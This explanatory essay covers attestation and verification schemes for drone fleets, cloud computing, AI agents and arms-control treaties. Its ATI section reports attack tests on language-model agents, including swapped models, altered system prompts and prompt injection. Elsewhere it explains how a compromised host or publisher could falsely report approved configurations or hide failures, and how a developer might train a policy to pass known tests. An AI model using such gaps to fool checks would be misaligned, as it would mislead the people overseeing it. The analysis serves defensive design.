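When two verifiers run, each sends its own nonce, and the extra report adds less than a second to a launch. If the verdicts differ, a third party can repeat both appraisals using the signed evidence and the two sets of appraisal rules.

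*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a more general version of this arrangement for software agents, modelled on how institutions control a doctor's prescriptions. Before taking a risky action, an agent asks a central hub for permission, and the hub issues a random identifier for that one request. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources, each with an expiry time and tied to the identifier. The hub applies a fixed rule to the statements and refuses by default. For a drone launch, the sources could be the two verifiers and the maintenance workshop.

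Salfeld-Nebgen points out that a signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. The sources also have to be independent in practice. If both verifiers copy their reference values from the first operator's server, two passes provide no more assurance than one.

A regulator needs different arrangements because it may arrive months after a crash. Operators should keep the evidence, certificates and reference values that applied on the day so that the regulator can repeat the appraisal. They should be cautious about giving the regulator a key that can ground aircraft directly, because one key with power over every fleet in a country would be a very attractive target. It is safer for the regulator to order the authorising body to withdraw a policy version, then check that the drones reject it.

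### Chip makers and cloud providers

Evidence reaches the party relying on it through a chain of certificates or signed tokens, and a dishonest company in that chain could falsify the result. Spina and colleagues distinguish three types of chain. Type A ends at the chip maker's public root key, with no other service in between. Type B adds a cloud provider's credential, or a service the provider runs to check the hardware report for its customer. Type C relies on a checking service run by the hardware maker. One machine can use more than one type, such as Type A for its main processor and Type C for its GPU.

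A party's "provider trust stance" is its decision about which types to accept:

| Stance | Accepts | Typical user |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-Inclusive | Types A, B and C | A customer that treats its cloud provider as part of its own system |
| Provider-Limited | A selection, such as A and B only | A company with regulatory or contractual restrictions |
| Provider-Independent | Type A only | An end user who did not choose the provider, or a party in another jurisdiction |

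The stance doesn't change what evidence the machine collects, so parties with different stances can use the same attestation cycle. If the first operator rents a server for a shared verifier from its usual cloud provider, that operator might reasonably be Provider-Inclusive. The second operator had no say in choosing the provider, so it should be Provider-Independent and follow the certificates to the chip maker's root itself.

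The name "Provider-Independent" is somewhat overstated. The scheme removes the provider from the chain of signatures, but the provider still houses the machine, so the second operator would still have to trust the provider not to open the case and extract the attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack.

The stances were written for cloud computing, but the drones raise a similar issue. The drone maker might offer an online service that checks each security chip and returns a signed statement that the chip is genuine. An operator that accepts this statement relies on the drone maker as well as the chip maker. The operator can avoid relying on the drone maker by asking for the chip's own certificates.

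### Appraising the evidence on board

Full evidence would show a competitor which software a drone runs, so the operators may not want to exchange it.

Spina and colleagues address this with a "split verifier". One program on the machine gathers the evidence, and another, the appraiser, compares it with the reference values. The appraiser runs inside the machine's protected environment or next to it, and only its signed verdict leaves.

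The split verifier keeps memory layouts, program hashes and process lists private. It also saves bandwidth, because checking a running kernel can require examining gigabytes of memory. Sending one gigabyte over the drones' 250-kilobit-per-second link would take almost nine hours, whereas a verdict fits in a few hundred bytes. The saving hardly matters for the launch check, because the evidence and certificates total only about 10 kB.

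In exchange, the other operator can no longer repeat the appraisal. It receives a signed "pass" from a program inside its competitor's drone, and has to trust that program. Three precautions would make this more reasonable:

- The root of trust should measure the appraiser, its rules and its reference values, and the signed verdict should include those hashes. The second operator can then review the appraiser once and check the hashes each time.
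- The appraiser should be out of reach of the kernel it judges. The framework allows it to run either as an ordinary program inside the same protected environment or at a higher privilege level. An intruder who controls the kernel could probably force an ordinary program to sign passes, so the higher level is much safer.
- The drone should store the full evidence in encrypted form and put its hash in the verdict. After an accident, an inspector can then open the evidence and repeat the appraisal.

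The framework also assumes that each machine has one overall verdict and that parties differ only in how much of the evidence behind it they see. That suits a cloud service whose users accept the same criteria. But the two drone operators may disagree about whether a policy version is acceptable, so the appraiser should apply each operator's rules separately and sign two verdicts.

### Public logs

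A transparency log is a public list that lets people add entries but reveals any attempt to change or remove one. The company that runs it builds a Merkle tree over the entries and regularly signs the tree's root and size. When the log grows, the company must be able to prove that the new tree contains all the old entries unchanged. Proving that one manifest is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

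Suppose the authorising body must log every manifest, and both verifiers reject any manifest without proof that it is in the log. The first operator might persuade the authorising body's officers to sign a special policy for its own drones. The second operator can see the policy if the officers log it, and its verifier refuses the drones if they don't.

The log's owner could show each operator a different list. To detect this, the operators need to compare the signed roots they have received, which takes only a short message. If they never compare them, each could hold a consistent log that the other has never seen.

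A log accepts dangerous policies as well as safe ones, so it helps only if somebody reads it. If the second operator checks it once a day, drones could fly many 45-minute missions under a bad policy before anyone notices. The operators could require each manifest to spend 24 hours in the log before any drone installs it. Urgent corrections would then need an exception that both operators sign.

Spina and colleagues also recommend logging the verdicts to catch a "lying publisher". The publisher sends out the verdicts, so an intruder who controls it could hide a failure. They claim that any difference between the published verdicts and the log would prove publicly that the publisher had lied. This works if the appraiser writes to the log by a separate route. If both copies pass through the publisher, it can withhold the failure from both, and the gap looks like the result of a lost radio link.

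Public verdicts can also reveal when and how often each drone flies. The operators could log only a hash of each verdict combined with a random value, and disclose the verdict itself to an inspector who asks.

### What an inspector learns from a hash

If the operators give the regulator only the hash of version 7's weights, the regulator can later confirm that a drone carries the same file, but it can't tell whether the policy keeps the drone away from houses, or even whether the file contains a flight policy. *Attestable Audit* makes the general point that when software is secret, a verifier learns only that something with a particular hash is running and has to trust the supplier about everything else.

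A hash can also reveal the contents of a small file. Nobody can guess 2 GiB of weights, but if the only unknown value in a settings file is a height limit between 1 and 500 metres, a competitor can hash all 500 possible files and see which one matches. Adding 32 secret random bytes to the file before hashing prevents this.

Traditionally, an inspector examines the policy under a confidentiality agreement. Reading a neural network's weights would reveal little, so the inspector would run tests and personally hash the tested file. This could work for one fleet, but it would be slow for a regulator with hundreds of operators, and each developer would have to trust every inspector with its most valuable file.

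#### Certifying a property without showing the policy

*Attestable Audit*, a paper for a security workshop that opens on 31 October 2026, proposes running the tests inside a TEE. For version 7, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The regulator specifies the tests. The auditing program is public, so anyone can work out its expected measurement.
2. The developer gives the secret weights to the auditing program inside the TEE.
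3. The program hashes the weights, runs the tests and records a verdict, such as the number of collisions in 10,000 simulated flights.
4. The TEE signs the program's measurement together with a value that ties the verdict to the weights.
5. A drone later reports the hash of its own weights. If the two hashes match, the regulator knows that the drone carries the weights that produced the verdict.

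Leaving out the fields for compiled software and private inputs, the value in step 4 is

$$\text{user data} = H(h_W \,\|\, \text{test configuration} \,\|\, \text{verdict})$$

where *h_W* is the hash of the weights. The developer can't attach a good verdict to different weights, because the signed value would no longer match.

For ordinary software, tests may examine the source code while the drone runs a compiled program, so the two must be linked. A companion method, attestable build, compiles the code in a TEE and signs the source's hash together with the compiled program's measurement. The regulator then checks that both certificates list the same source and build settings, and that the drone reports that measurement.

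This design suits the drones quite well because only the auditing computer needs a server-class TEE, while each drone can report its hash with a TPM. One certificate covers all 40 drones, and it needs no nonce because it describes a finished test. If the chip maker later revokes the firmware the auditing computer used, the developer has to rerun the tests.

A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the paper advises the relying party to specify the test configuration. Even then, a developer who knows the simulated flights in advance could train the policy to pass them. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the flights at random after the developer submits the hash of the weights.

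The working prototype uses Intel's SGX to check the syntax of a Python script and scan the script for security faults, then produces a signed certificate. The paper only sketches how this would work for model weights, which would need a GPU with confidential computing. Nobody has yet shown what resources it would take to audit a policy like version 7 in this way.

Citing TEE.fail, *Attestable Audit* recommends that the auditing computer be hosted by a third party with no reason to attack either side, although in theory the TEE makes it irrelevant who owns the computer. A developer that hosted it might forge certificates, and another dishonest host might steal the developer's code. The paper considers cloud providers natural candidates because they keep outsiders away from their machines. A cloud provider seems a reasonable host for two drone companies, unless it also sells drone inspections.

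### A federation with no shared root

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies federated trust to software agents. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, and partners exchange only these authorities' public keys. Each authority can certify only its own organisation's agents, so someone who steals its key can't impersonate another organisation's agents.

In the design, an organisation that receives a request checks the calling agent's identity and certificate. It also checks that the agent's model, tools and system prompt match an approved list, and then limits what the agent may do. The answers to the four questions are unusual:

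- The calling organisation sets the reference values for its own agents, and its certificate authority writes them into each agent's identity token.
- The receiving organisation runs the verifier.
- There is no hardware root. The agent's own host computer reports what the agent is running.
- Each organisation keeps its own revocation list and can cut off a partner entirely.

Nguyen and Husain's system catches an intruder who swaps an agent's model if the host still reports accurately. A dishonest organisation can approve any system prompt it likes, or have its host report the approved prompt while running another. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect false reports from a compromised host.

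The simulation included eight organisations, two of which took part in the attack tests. Across 14 kinds of attack and five language models, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% once all the blocking checks were on. Checking the configuration raised the figure from 0% to 100% for swapped models and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts. The defences did little against prompt injection, which they were not designed to stop.

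These percentages are weaker evidence about organisations that distrust each other than they appear to be. Nguyen and Husain state that their attestation checks are simple comparisons and hashes within a single process, with no signed reports. They argue that a signature would add nothing in the simulation, because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That is correct, but between real organisations an untrusted party does produce it. The simulation also checked only the first agent that a request reached, and didn't check again when the request moved to another organisation. The team has released a package that uses signed tokens, but the attack results don't come from it.

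The simulation's log has a related weakness. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, which exposes changes in the middle of the log but not the deletion of its latest entries. A partner that kept a signed record of the log's length would notice such a deletion.

### Agreements between states

Rival states have no regulator above them, and each may distrust the other's chips. Researchers have nevertheless proposed cryptographic ways to verify limits on military autonomy or AI development.

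In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A state would keep a secret record of each attack, including the evidence that a person was in control, and give a hash of the record to a treaty organisation. If someone later alleged that a weapon had chosen its own target, inspectors could demand the record and check it against the hash. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the state submitted the hash, but not that the record was true.

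States could also register the hashes of the control policies in their declared drones and let inspectors compare them with the hashes of the policies on randomly chosen aircraft. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that, to verify agreements on AI development, specialised AI chips should occasionally save a hash of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show a training history that accounts for the saved hashes.

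Supporters argue that a state will never give its weapon software to a rival, and that inspecting the outside of a drone can't show whether a person controls it. With hashes, the state can commit to a version or a record without revealing it. An honest state could also use its records to rebut a false accusation. Even partial checks might deter cheating, since a state that falsifies one record has to keep it consistent with everything else inspectors may find.

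The most serious objection is that attestation covers only the machines a state declares. If it declares 500 drones and hides 500 more, every report from the declared ones can be correct. Small drones are easy to hide and often use commercial parts. Large data centres are harder to hide because they need big buildings and a large power supply, so attestation looks more promising for limits on very large training runs than on drones.

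A drone can also load a different 2 GiB policy in seconds, while inspectors may need days to arrive. Frequent attestation would leave less time for an undetected swap, but a rival could learn from the reports how many drones are active and perhaps where they are. A military force is unlikely to accept that risk during a war, when the limits would matter most.

A state that makes its own chips can keep copies of their attestation keys or build chips that sign false measurements. Buying chips from the rival would only let the rival do the same. The states could jointly design a simple chip and have inspectors dismantle a random sample from each batch. If 20 chips in a batch of 200 had been altered, dismantling 20 would give about an 89% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, which could be very difficult if it involved only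 a few transistors.
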